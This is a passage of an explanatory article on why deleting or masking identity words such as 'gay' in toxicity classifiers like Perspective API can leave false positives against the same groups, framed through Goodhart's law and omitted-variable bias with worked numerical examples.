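# Why removing identity words from toxicity models can leave them unfair to the same groups: an explanation from Goodhart's law

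## How does a word for a group come to count as evidence of toxicity?

A toxicity classifier scores how likely a text is to be rude, abusive or hateful. Websites use these scores to decide which comments to hide, delay or send to a human moderator. In 2017, users of one prominent classifier noticed that it gave high scores to harmless sentences because they contained an identity term, meaning a word that names a social group, such as "gay", "Muslim" or "deaf". A classifier can still flag harmless comments about the same groups too often after the obvious repair, which is to list such words and delete them. One explanation draws on Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once people target it. The words acquired their weight in the first place largely from how often they appeared in toxic and harmless training examples.

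### What toxicity classifiers do

Perspective API was the prominent classifier, a free service launched in 2017 by Jigsaw, a unit of Google. A website sends it a comment and gets back a number between 0 and 1. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" one that is likely to make a reader leave the discussion. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) report in *Bye Bye Perspective API* that the service handled 500 million requests a day at its peak, and that the New York Times and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. They also found 29 papers in which developers used the scores to filter the training text of large language models (the systems behind chatbots), and 61 that used them to evaluate such models. Errors in the classifier therefore affected work on language models as well as comment sections. The service's last day is December 31, 2026, according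 to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Alternatives include OpenAI's moderation endpoint and Llama Guard, an open model whose operator writes the definition of unacceptable content into the instructions.

The operator turns a score into a decision by choosing a threshold and a consequence. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangements. A human moderator may see every score as guidance, or see only the comments that score near the threshold. The software may also remove high-scoring comments without human review, a practice Jigsaw discouraged.

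Classifiers of this kind learn from comments that people have labelled. For the Wikipedia data behind Jigsaw's early work, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, took comments from the pages where editors argue over articles and had at least ten paid online workers judge whether each one contained a personal attack. In the standard version, the majority answer became the label. Agreement was moderate, at 0.45 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A companion dataset, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, has toxicity judgements for more than 100,000 comments.

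During training, the model outputs a probability *p* that a comment is toxic. The penalty is −log *p* if the comment's label is "toxic" and −log(1 − *p*) if it is "harmless", so a confident wrong answer gets a large penalty. A program adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce the average penalty over all the comments. The developers supply no dictionary and no rule about what an insult is. Any word whose presence helps predict the labels gains influence on the score.

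Jigsaw's first models were convolutional neural networks, which detect short runs of words. From 2018 the field moved to a two-step method, which *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) made standard. In pre-training, the model learns to fill in hidden words in general text (for BERT, 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia). In fine-tuning, developers add one output layer and train the whole model further on labelled examples of a single task, which took an hour or less on Google's hardware of the time. A fine-tuned classifier has therefore already learned a lot about which words tend to occur together before it is trained on labelled comments. Many classifiers in 2026 skip fine-tuning. Developers instead describe the task to a general language model and ask it to classify the text.

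### Two kinds of error, and the gap between groups

A classifier's false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags as toxic, and its false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that it misses. The group gap is the difference in either rate between comments about one group and other comments. The counts in this table are invented.

| Comments | Harmless | Flagged in error | False positive rate | Toxic | Missed | False negative rate |
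|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the group | 100 | 20 | 20% | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| All others | 1,600 | 48 | 3% | 200 | 40 | 20% |

Here the group gap in false positives is 17 percentage points. The gap in false negatives is in the opposite direction, because a classifier that is more likely to flag any comment about the group also misses less of the abuse. The classifier makes 118 mistakes across all 2,000 comments, so its accuracy is 94.1%, and a developer who looked only at that figure would not notice either gap.

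### "I am a gay man"

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) report in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* that early versions of Jigsaw's model gave "unreasonably high toxicity scores" to harmless statements such as "I am a gay man". Engadget's *Google’s comment-ranking system will be a hit with the alt-right* (2017) reported that the public service gave "I am a gay black woman" a score of 87% and rated "I am a man" as least toxic. Slides by Vasserman, a Jigsaw engineer, titled *Conversation—AI*, show that a naively trained model gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a score of 0.82 and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" a score of 0.46.

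Most of the training comments that contained identity terms were abusive, and too few were harmless for the model to learn that the words themselves are neutral. Google's account of the episode rules out careless labelling as the cause. The team had audited the labels before release, and the model had done well on its test data. After users complained, a second audit found that the labels on comments with identity terms were correct as well.

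Dixon and colleagues give the figures. Their training set had 127,820 comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments and in 0.5% of comments overall. Bayes' rule turns these frequencies round and gives the chance that a comment is toxic if it contains the word. It needs one more number, the share of all comments that are toxic, which was 9.6% in the team's test set:

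P(toxic | "gay") = P("gay" | toxic) × P(toxic) / P("gay") ≈ 0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58

About 640 of the 127,820 comments contained "gay", and of these roughly 370 were toxic and 270 harmless. Because the inputs are rounded, "3%" could stand for anything from 2.5% to 3.5%, which puts the toxic share of comments containing "gay" between 0.48 and 0.67. Even the low end is five times the rate for all comments.

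The same calculation gives lower figures for the other words in the table. It gives about 0.48 for "queer", 0.38 for "homosexual", 0.19 for "muslim" and 0.11 for "black", while "atheist" and "heterosexual" fall slightly below the average. These figures are rough because those for the rarer words rest on a single significant figure. Google's statement that most comments with identity terms were toxic therefore fits "gay", and perhaps "queer", but not the other eleven words that Dixon and colleagues tabulate. Even a word below one half does harm if it pushes the score up.

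How much an identity word raises a comment's toxicity score depends on the other words in the comment. "Gay" was about thirteen times as common in toxic comments as in harmless ones, but in a long, courteous paragraph many other words lower the score. In "I am a gay man", the other four words carry almost no information about toxicity. The sentence's length also raises its score, because toxic comments in this dataset tended to be short. According to Vasserman's slides, the bias was indeed worse for short comments.

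The 9.6% is higher than the natural rate of abuse on Wikipedia. In a random sample of comments, Wulczyn and colleagues found personal attacks in only 0.9%. That was too few to train on, so they added comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for attacking others, which raised the share to 11.7%. Such enrichment is normal practice. In *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection*, Garg, Masud and colleagues (2022) note that harmful posts make up no more than 3% of tweets, and that searching by keyword or user to find more of them can create links between words and toxicity. If "gay" kept the same frequency within toxic and within harmless comments but only 0.9% of comments were toxic, the chance that a comment containing the word is toxic would drop from 0.58 to about 0.10. This is only an illustration, because personal attacks and toxicity are not quite the same category, but part of the word's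 association with toxicity clearly comes from how people assembled the data.

### Why training leaves the link in place

Suppose a model could use only the word "gay" to judge whether a comment is toxic. For the 640 comments, it would do best by predicting a probability of 0.58 every time, for an average penalty of 0.68 (in natural logarithms). If it ignored the word and predicted the general rate of 0.096, the average penalty would be 1.39, about twice as much. Training that minimises average error will therefore teach the model to link the word with toxicity, because the link reduces its error on the training data.

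A model would do better to distinguish "gay" as an insult from "gay" as a description. Dixon and colleagues point out that their networks could in principle capture such context, but with so few harmless examples, the model had "no error signal" to force the distinction. The 270 harmless comments containing the word are 0.2% of the training set, so flagging all of them would lower accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. The test set came from the same source, and at the same frequencies its 31,866 comments would include only about 70 harmless ones with the word. A model could therefore do well on the test set and still give a mention of a film festival a toxicity score of 0.82.

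This can happen even when the labellers aren't prejudiced. *Unintended Bias in Machine Learning*, an explanation from Jigsaw's Conversation AI research project, describes an extreme case. If every comment that mentions sexuality happens to be an attack, training will probably produce a model that treats any discussion of sexuality as toxic, however representative the labellers are.

Later experiments on a larger dataset, 450,000 comments from news sites, show that high average accuracy can hide much lower accuracy on some groups. In *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests for models that meet unfamiliar data, a classifier trained in the ordinary way, to minimize average error, was right on 92.2% of comments overall but on only 57.4% of toxic comments that mentioned "other religions". *Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) compared several training methods on the same data. Training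 for average error gave the highest average accuracy but the lowest accuracy on the worst group, which the paper attributes to the link between toxicity and mentions of certain groups. That explanation is probably too simple, because a model that treated every mention of a religion as a sign of abuse would catch toxic comments about religions, and the *WILDS* classifier missed many of them. Rebalancing toxic and harmless comments in training, without regard to groups, raised the worst-group accuracy to 69.2%, so some of the shortfall came from the scarcity of toxic comments.

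Later models also linked identity terms to toxicity. In 2024, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues sent five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that words such as "gay", "jews" and "black" still contributed to false alarms. One of their methods, a swap test, replaces one identity term with another and checks whether the score changes. They also counted words in HateXplain, a public dataset of labelled posts. There, 85% of the sentences containing neutral terms for marginalised groups were labelled "hate speech", a heavier skew than in the Wikipedia data.

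The newest models do better on the simple cases. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four current language models in September 2026 on 421 sentence patterns, each filled in for seven groups. All four scored above 0.95 on balanced accuracy, which gives hateful and harmless sentences equal weight. When only the identity term varied, differences in false positives between groups largely disappeared. The apparent gap in the full test came from reclaimed slurs (insults that members of a group use about themselves), which the test includes for only some groups. Two models still missed hateful statements about women more often than the same statements about other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) traced false positives in longer or less tidy text to whole topics, especially politics,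 and concluded that keyword filters alone would not fix them.

### A real pattern and a bad reason

A spurious association holds in the training data but is no reason for the label, as with the link between "gay" and toxicity in the Wikipedia data. *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification* (2020) calls a word's link to a label genuine if, all else being equal, one would expect the word to be a determining factor in choosing that label. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, draws the same distinction with restaurant reviews. If reviewers happen to like pizza, then both "pizza" and "amazing" predict praise in "the pizza was amazing". The sentence is still praise if "pizza" becomes "movie", but not if "amazing" becomes "greasy". "Pizza" is therefore informative about the label although the label does not depend on it, and such links tend to break when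 the setting changes. On a forum for gay parents, where "gay" often comes up in ordinary conversation, 0.58 would be far too high.

Identity terms fit this account only in part. In *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, Joshi, Pan and He (2022) distinguish two properties of a word. Its probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if another word replaced it. Its probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding it to a text would produce the label. Joshi and colleagues call a word spurious when its sufficiency is low, and divide spurious words into those that are irrelevant to the label and those that are necessary but need context. In "I am a gay man", the identity term is irrelevant to toxicity, as "tall" would be. In "I hate all gay people", it is necessary, because replacing "gay people" with "wet socks" would make the sentence harmless. An identity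 term is never enough to make a comment toxic, but it can contribute to the toxicity. This distinction matters in practice. When they tested models on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, they found that removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly hurt its performance.

### Bias in the model, unfairness in its use

Dixon and colleagues distinguish unintended bias from unfairness. Every classifier has some intended bias; a toxicity model, for example, is supposed to score toxic comments higher. Unintended bias is a difference in performance that the model was not meant to have. They use "unfairness" for the harm that follows when someone applies the model and different people are treated differently.

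The same biased model can be unfair to different people, or to no one, depending on how a website uses its scores. Suppose a model scores every comment containing "gay" above a threshold. If the site deletes every comment above the threshold, this disadvantages people who want to write about gay life. If moderators check every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing "gay" appear sooner and everyone else waits longer. If moderators check comments in the same order but the site publishes them all at once, the bias may not disadvantage any of the commenters.

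Because the harm depends so much on the use, the team set out to measure and reduce the bias. By a common standard, a model should work equally well for different groups of people, but comments seldom come with reliable information about who wrote them. So the team looked at comments *about* different groups. To keep the task manageable, they narrowed these to comments containing any of 51 identity terms that they listed by hand. They described this as only a first step.

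Jigsaw added harmless examples of the listed words to the training data. Deleting or masking the words, which this report calls scrubbing, is simpler and requires no new comments. A developer can scrub only the training data, so that the model is never trained on "gay" beside a label, or can also scrub the texts that the model later scores, so that "I am a gay man" becomes "I am a man". Scrubbing both guarantees that the model passes every swap test on the list, whatever else it has learned, because two sentences that differ only in their listed words become identical before the model scores them.

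## What does Goodhart's law say, and what is the proxy measure here?

Every fully scrubbed model passes the swap test, so passing it doesn't show whether such a model is fair. Central banks had a similar problem with the money supply in the 1970s, which is where Goodhart's law comes from.

### From monetary targets to machine learning

In the early 1970s, central banks could not set inflation directly, so many tried to control it by setting targets for the money supply. Money can be measured in several ways, and each country tended to choose the measure that had so far had the most stable relation to inflation. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, recount that in most cases the relation broke down once the measure became a target.

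The British economist Charles Goodhart commented on these failures in a paper for a Sydney conference in July 1975, which the Reserve Bank of Australia (1990) identifies as the first reference to the law. Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". In an encyclopedia entry that a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart later called this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Even so, the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets, although the oil shock and inflation of 1973–74 might have upset many economic relations anyway.

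The popular version of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart's own version is more useful here because it is about a relation between two quantities, and a swap test is only worth running if its result is related to how the classifier treats comments about different groups.

A proxy measure is an easily measured quantity that stands in for a goal. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as what happens when optimisation makes the statistical relation between the proxy and the goal collapse. This definition excludes measures that were never related to the goal, because they had no relation for optimisation to destroy. Those are simply bad measures.

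Thomas and Uminsky argue that the law matters more in machine learning because training a neural network means optimising a measure, usually the average penalty for wrong answers. With identity words, though, the measure at issue is whatever the developer uses to check that the classifier has become fair.

### The goal and three measures of it

The goal is a classifier with the same false positive rate on harmless comments about every group. Checking this directly takes many harmless, labelled comments about each group, but ordinary test data contains few. A word list allows measures that need less of this data.

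The easiest measure to compute needs no model. It is a count of how often the listed words occur in the training data and how often they occur in toxic comments.

A developer can also measure how much weight the trained model gives to the listed words. A neural network doesn't store this weight as a single number, but a simple check is to enter an identity term on its own and look at the toxicity score.

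The swap test looks at whole sentences. Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, give it a formal definition under the name "counterfactual token fairness". Let *f*(*x*) be the toxicity score of a text *x* that contains a listed word, and let *S*(*x*) be the set of texts that result from exchanging that word for each of the other listed words. The swap gap of the text is the average change in score:

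gap(*x*) = average of |*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)| over all *x*′ in *S*(*x*)

The classifier's swap gap is the average of gap(*x*) over all texts that contain a listed word. A swap gap of zero means that no exchange changes a score.

For example, Garg and colleagues report that an ordinary classifier gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98. With "Muslim" in place of "gay", the score was 0.46, with "Jewish" 0.28, and with "straight" 0.02. If those four words were the whole list, the swap gap of the first sentence would be (0.52 + 0.70 + 0.96) / 3, or about 0.73.

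Swapping one identity word for another should sometimes change the toxicity score. For example, "That's so gay" is a common insult in internet forums, but "That's so straight" is not. Garg and colleagues expected such cases mostly among toxic comments, so they concentrated on harmless ones. They also used only texts of at most ten tokens (roughly, words), because swaps in longer texts often produce nonsense.

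A model can have a swap gap of zero without meeting the goal, even before anyone optimises anything. Garg and colleagues point out that a classifier may pass a test of one and completely fail a test of the other, because different groups come up in different contexts. They give the pair "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple". A swap test would compare "Jews go to temple" with "Christians go to temple". If a model scored both temple sentences as toxic, and both "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to church" as harmless, its swap gap would be zero, but it would still flag what people actually write about Jews.

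### The regressional variant

Garrabrant proposed four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law, and the joint paper later gave a simple model of each. In these models, *G* is the goal and *M* is the measure. Higher is better for both, so a small swap gap counts as a high *M*.

The regressional variant needs only an imperfect measure:

*M* = *G* + random noise

Anyone who picks the candidate with the highest *M* is selecting partly for a good *G* and partly for noise that happened to raise *M*. *New paper*, a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives an example from basketball. Height helps, but the best player was 6'3", and a random seven-foot person would probably not be as good.

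Suppose a developer trains fifty copies of a toxicity classifier that differ only in their random starting weights, and keeps the copy with the smallest swap gap on a few hundred test sentences. Some of that copy's lead comes from luck with those sentences. If *G* and the noise are independent and normally distributed, with variances *a* and *b*, the expected real share of the lead is *a*/(*a* + *b*), which is half when the variances are equal.

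The developer was still right to choose that copy. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) analyses what happens in the normally distributed case as the cut-off on *M* rises. Among the candidates above the cut-off, the correlation between measure and goal shrinks towards zero, roughly halving each time the cut-off doubles. The measure can therefore stop being informative about those candidates while the goal keeps improving, provided that the goal varies more than the noise. The paper calls this case "benign". In its "weak" case, the goal stalls below its maximum. In its "strong" case, the goal falls to its minimum, which happens in an example where the gap between measure and goal is occasionally enormous and is largest when the goal is low.

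Some regressional effect is always present, since no measure is exact. But it doesn't explain masking well, because masking produces a perfect swap score on the first attempt, without anyone searching for a copy of the model that scores well by chance.

### The extremal variant

Here the relation between measure and goal is different at extreme values:

*G* = *M* + *x* when *M* is at or below some limit, and *G* = *M* + *y* when *M* is above it

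Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings no longer match the damage. The relation can also fail when someone fits a simple rule to ordinary cases and then relies on it in far more extreme ones. MIRI's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", who needed leg braces to walk.

Garg and colleagues varied the pressure on the measure in an experiment. They trained convolutional networks on 160,000 Wikipedia comments, and for some networks they added a second penalty to the usual one for wrong answers. The second penalty was the average change in the model's raw output when a listed word was swapped, multiplied by a number λ, so a higher λ pushed the swap gap down harder. For comparison, they trained one model on extra comments with swapped words and another with all the listed words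 masked, in the training data and in the texts it later scored. The list had 35 words, and they left other identity terms off it to test whether the improvement would carry over to them. They measured the gaps on comments from another forum.

| Training method | Swap gap, listed words | Swap gap, unlisted words | Gap in false positives | Gap in false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.140 | 0.091 | 0.084 | 0.082 |
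| Extra swapped comments | 0.127 | 0.087 | 0.065 | 0.083 |
| Swap penalty, λ = 0.05 | 0.071 | 0.078 | 0.058 | 0.078 |
| Swap penalty, λ = 1 | 0.007 | 0.084 | 0.039 | 0.104 |
| Swap penalty, λ = 5 | 0.002 | 0.076 | 0.041 | 0.112 |
| Listed words masked | 0.000 | 0.090 | 0.039 | 0.114 |

The last two columns give the average difference in error rates between pairs of identity terms. Mild pressure narrowed the gaps in both false positives and false negatives. Strong pressure brought the false positive gap down to about 0.04, where it stayed while the swap gap fell from 0.007 to zero. Meanwhile, the false negative gap grew from 0.082 to more than 0.11.

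With λ = 5, the model got 83 comments wrong that the ordinary model had got right, all of them toxic comments with identity terms. One of the researchers judged that in 27 of these, swapping the identity term should have changed the answer, because the comment was toxic due to the group it named. A model that has learned to treat every group word alike will tend to miss such comments. At moderate values, a smaller swap gap meant that the model had stopped giving too much weight to words like "gay", but near zero it also meant that the model had stopped taking those words into account when they mattered.

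That is a reasonable example of an extremal effect, but most of the damage is to a second goal, which is to catch abuse equally well for every group. Going to the extreme did no harm on false positives, but it brought no further improvement.

### The adversarial variant

In the adversarial variant, a second party with a different goal exploits the measure. Manheim and Garrabrant write the first party's measure as its goal plus *X*, the difference between the two. The second party favours cases that have a high *X* and serve its own interests, so selecting on the measure serves the wrong goal. Incentives can produce the same result. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect the reward.

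Goodhart's monetary case partly involves incentives. In his encyclopedia entry, he explains that a new control gives the people under it a reason to change their behaviour, and that the authorities may also want to show they have met their own targets.

The swap test can lose its meaning even if nobody acts in bad faith. Some people might, of course. People who post abuse could switch to words that aren't on the list, and a vendor whose customers rely on the test when buying could mask the listed words and do nothing else. But a developer who masks those words because they want a fair classifier would get the same perfect score as the vendor.

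### The causal variant, and why it fits best

The causal variant arises when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, and the action breaks the measure's link to the goal. In MIRI's example, a person notices that tall people are good at basketball and takes up the game to grow taller. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish three forms of this variant, each with a counterpart in toxicity classification.

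The measure and the goal may share a cause, since a lopsided collection of comments produces both a large swap gap and unfair false positives. Adding harmless comments about the affected groups, as Jigsaw did, addresses that cause and should reduce both. Any remaining differences in the swap gap will come from other sources, so the measure may be less informative than before, even though the classifier is better.

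There may also be an intermediate step between the goal and the measure. A neural network represents each word as a list of numbers, and whatever it has learned about a group can affect the swap test only through the representations of the listed words. If training makes those representations nearly identical, the swap gap shrinks even if the rest of the network hasn't changed. In Garg and colleagues' ordinary model, the average similarity between pairs of identity terms was 0.25, where 1 means their representations point in the same direction. In the model with λ = 5, it was 0.87.

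The third form is "metric manipulation", in which someone changes only the measure itself. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who changes the grades. The pupils have learned no more than before, and the grades no longer reflect how much they have learned.

Scrubbing has this structure for all three measures. Deleting the listed words from the training data reduces their count to zero. Replacing them all with one marker, both in the training data and in the texts the model later scores, removes any separate influence they had and brings the swap gap to zero. The developer does not examine or correct how the model treats the rest of the comment in any of these steps.

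A model can have a swap gap of zero and still classify harmless sentences as toxic. The masked model of Garg and colleagues gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.61, and the same score with "straight", "Jewish" or "Muslim" in place of "gay". The swap gap for these sentences is zero, but all four are harmless and score above the team's threshold of 0.5. The ordinary model had put only the first above it. "Christian" was not on the masking list, and "Some people are Christian" scored 0.16. If someone added "Christian" to the test but not to the masking list, the gap for "Some people are gay" would rise from zero to about 0.11.

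The causal variant involves intervening on the proxy, whereas the regressional and extremal variants involve selecting on it. If a developer trained many classifiers on comments from different sources, without masking identity terms, and selected those with the smallest swap gaps, the selected classifiers would probably treat whole comments more fairly too, because balanced data tends to produce both results. A small gap would therefore be evidence of good data. Masking produces a gap of zero from any data, so a zero gap is evidence only of the masking.

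The comparison with the teacher is inexact because hiding the word "gay" removes one real cause of false alarms, whereas changing a grade teaches the pupil nothing. In the table, masking cut the gap in false positives by more than half. The listed words are part of the unfairness as well as a way to measure it. Metric manipulation describes only the part of the unfairness that reaches the score by other routes, such as co-occurring words. The larger that part is, the better the causal variant fits a given classifier. There are competing explanations for the remaining unfairness, and some don't involve Goodhart's law.

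In 2017 Garrabrant wrote that no good AI example of the causal variant came to mind, because most AI was not acting in the kind of environment where the problem would arise. That reasoning was about AI systems that act, whereas in the toxicity case the developer acts and the AI system is measured.

### What the explanation predicts

If scrubbing produces a Goodhart effect, three things should be true. Before anyone targets the measure, it should track unfairness, so terms that score worse on it should have more false positives. When a developer targets the measure, it should improve. Afterwards, it should carry little information about how unfair the classifier still is.

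The middle prediction is hardly a test, because masking guarantees it. The other two could fail. If the measure had never tracked false positives, there would be no relation to lose, and the word list would have been a bad idea from the start. If false positives kept falling in step with the measure, including for groups that nobody had listed, the measure would still have worked as a proxy after becoming a target.

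There is decent evidence for the first prediction. Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pre-trained model similar to BERT, on the Wikipedia comments and compared 50 identity terms. A 10% increase in the prevalence of toxic mentions of a term was associated with a 6.3% higher false positive rate, after controlling for the term's frequency and the length of the toxic comments. They also measured how negatively the model completed sentences about each group before fine-tuning. A large increase in that negativity, one standard deviation, was associated with only a 3.7% higher false positive rate. These are correlations across terms, which is all the first prediction requires.

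The results so far on the third prediction agree in direction but differ in degree. In Garg and colleagues' table, the three models with almost no swap gap on listed words still had a gap of about 0.04 in false positives, and masking barely changed the swap gap on unlisted words (0.090 with masking, 0.091 without). Steed and colleagues tried to control RoBERTa's false positives by changing how often the terms appeared in the fine-tuning data, but the pattern of unfairness hardly changed. They concluded that such counts are "still only proxies for dataset bias", because changing them does not alter the sentences in which people use the words. In *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022) masked the listed words in BERT's fine-tuning data, but the false positive rates for "gay" and "homosexual" did not fall.

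So masking more than halved the gap in one experiment but did not help the worst-affected terms in the other. The experiments used different measures and test data, which may explain some of the difference. The models also differed, as Garg and colleagues used convolutional networks and the other experiment used BERT, which could have learned in pre-training which other words tend to appear near "gay".

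## How can unfairness survive when the listed words have no influence?

Deleting an identity term from a comment leaves in place the other words people use when writing about that group. If most of the training comments about the group are toxic, a toxicity classifier can learn to treat those words as evidence of toxicity. It will then flag harmless comments about the group even though it never sees the identity term.

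### A worked example

Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled comments. Of these, 1,000 are about one group and contain its name, which is on the word list. The other 9,000 don't mention the group. One unlisted word, such as "mosque" if the group is Muslims, occurs in 80% of the comments about the group and in 1% of the others. Within each set, the word is as common in harmless comments as in toxic ones. No other word helps predict whether a comment is toxic or about the group.

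| Comments | Toxic | Toxic, with the unlisted word | Harmless | Harmless, with the unlisted word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the group | 600 | 480 | 400 | 320 |
| All others | 400 | 4 | 8,600 | 86 |

The model estimates the chance that a comment is toxic and flags it if that chance is at least 50%. According to *Classification*, a chapter of an online textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, this cut-off produces the fewest mistakes when flagging a harmless comment is as bad as missing a toxic one.

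Before any scrubbing, a comment's score depends only on whether it contains the group's name. Of the 1,000 comments that do, 600 are toxic, so the model scores each one 0.60 and flags them all, including the 400 harmless ones. Of the other 9,000 comments, 400 are toxic, so each gets a score of about 0.04. The unlisted word doesn't affect the score, because 60% of the comments about the group are toxic with or without it.

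Now the developer deletes the group's name from the training data and from every text that the model later scores. The unlisted word becomes the best cue left:

P(toxic | unlisted word) = (480 + 4) / (800 + 90) = 484/890 ≈ 0.54

That is above the cut-off, so the model flags every comment with the unlisted word.

| | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless comments about the group flagged | 400 of 400 (100%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
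| Other harmless comments flagged | 0 of 8,600 (0%) | 86 of 8,600 (1%) |
| Toxic comments about the group caught | 600 of 600 | 480 of 600 |
| Other toxic comments caught | 0 of 400 | 4 of 400 |
| Accuracy | 92.0% | 90.8% |
| Swap gap | 0.56 | 0 |

For the last row, suppose the list also includes names for other groups, none of which occur in this data. Before the deletion, replacing the group's name with one of those would have lowered a comment's score from 0.60 to 0.04. After the deletion, the swap gap is exactly zero, as it is for any fully scrubbed model, but the group gap in false positives has only narrowed from 100 percentage points to 79.

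Nobody has to intend this result. A model that flagged nothing would be right on 90.0% of the comments, and using the unlisted word raises that to 90.8%. Training that rewards fewer mistakes will therefore produce a model that uses the word.

Replacing the group's name with a marker would be worse here than deleting it. The marker would appear in exactly the comments that used to contain the name, so 60% of the comments with a marker would be toxic, and the model would again flag all 400 harmless ones, even though the swap gap would still be zero. On a real list that covers many groups, the marker gets roughly the average weight of all the words it replaces. This fits the results of Garg and colleagues, whose masked model scored "Some people are gay" lower than the ordinary model did and "Some people are straight" higher.

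### Where the weight goes

Statisticians call this effect omitted-variable bias. When someone leaves a relevant variable out of a model, the weights on the variables that correlate with it change to compensate. Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, applies the idea to discrimination with an invented society in which monthly pay is 1,000, plus 100 for each year of education, minus 500 for immigrants. A data scientist who fits a model to figures for ten people, leaving out ethnicity to be fair, instead gets 602 plus 128 for each year of education. The extra 28 per year comes from the penalty on immigrants, who have less education on average in this data.

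The same algebra gives the result for the toxicity example. Let *s* be 1 if a comment contains the listed word and 0 if not, and let *x* do the same for the unlisted word. The full model is

chance of toxicity = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x* + *βs*

with *b*₀ = 0.044, *b*₁ = 0 and *β* = 0.600 − 0.044 = 0.556. If the developer removes *s* and fits the model again, the weight of *x* changes from *b*₁ to *b*₁ + Δ, where

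Δ = *β* × Cov(*x*, *s*) / Var(*x*)

The fraction is the slope that results from using *x* to predict *s*. Textbooks such as *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) present the formula in this way, as the weight of the missing variable times the slope of an auxiliary regression. For two words that are either present or absent, the slope is a difference between two proportions. The listed word was in 800 of the 890 comments with the unlisted word, and in 200 of the 9,110 comments without it:

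slope = 800/890 − 200/9,110 = 0.899 − 0.022 = 0.877

The unlisted word's weight therefore rises from 0 to 0.556 × 0.877 = 0.487. This matches the difference, counted directly, between the share of comments that are toxic with the unlisted word (54.4%) and without it (516 of 9,110, or 5.7%).

So the better the co-occurring word predicts the listed word, the more of the listed word's old weight it takes on. As Žliobaitė points out, this shift remains even with unlimited comments of the same kind, because the shifted weights give the best prediction available from the remaining words.

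The amount of unfairness that survives varies a lot. In the pay example, immigrants have 4 years of education on average and natives 6.6, so the extra 28 per year of education costs immigrants about 73 relative to natives. That is only 15% of the original 500 penalty, because education predicts ethnicity poorly in this data. On these figures, leaving out ethnicity reduces the average penalty and shifts some of it to natives, although Žliobaitė concludes that leaving out the sensitive variable is likely to amplify discrimination. A native with one year of education, for example, should earn 1,100 but would get 730. In the toxicity example, the 86 harmless comments that contain the unlisted word but are not about the group are penalized in a similar way.

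Real classifiers are more complex than sums of word weights, and the transfer can begin before anyone deletes a word. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (2022) gives the example of ridge regression, which penalises large weights. It gives two equivalent features a weight of 0.5 each, but if one is missing, it gives the other a weight of 1. So a word that co-occurs with an identity word may already have some influence in the original model.

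Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, prove a version of the product form for any model that predicts as well as possible from its input, whether or not it is a weighted sum. They study labels that unfairly favour one group, and in their experiments they added an artificial advantage for men to real admissions scores. A model inherits a bias equal to the size of that unfair advantage times the degree to which the input reveals the group. In the toxicity example the labels are correct and the collection of comments is lopsided, but the situation is the same for the model because in both cases the average label differs between groups and the input reveals which group a text concerns.

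### When scrubbing closes the gap

Žliobaitė's formula gives no shift in two cases. The first is *β* = 0, where the listed word had no weight of its own to pass on. This happens if the training comments about the group are no more toxic than the rest, or if the classifier recognises abuse so well from other words that the group's name adds nothing. In either case the word was doing no harm, so there was no need to delete it.

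The other case is Cov(*x*, *s*) = 0, meaning that nothing else in the text is related to the listed word. Some short sentences come close. Once the developer deletes the listed word from "I am a gay man", the remaining words don't reveal it. The sentences that made the problem famous in 2017 are therefore among those for which deletion works best. *Classification* makes a similar exception for small sets of features that researchers have chosen by hand to be roughly independent, but the vocabulary of a comment section is large and many of its words are related.

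There is a third way for the gap to close, which is that the co-occurring word is too weak to push a comment over the cut-off. Suppose it occurs in 5% of the other comments instead of 1%. Then 1,250 comments contain it, of which 500 are toxic:

P(toxic | unlisted word) = (480 + 20) / (800 + 450) = 500/1,250 = 0.40

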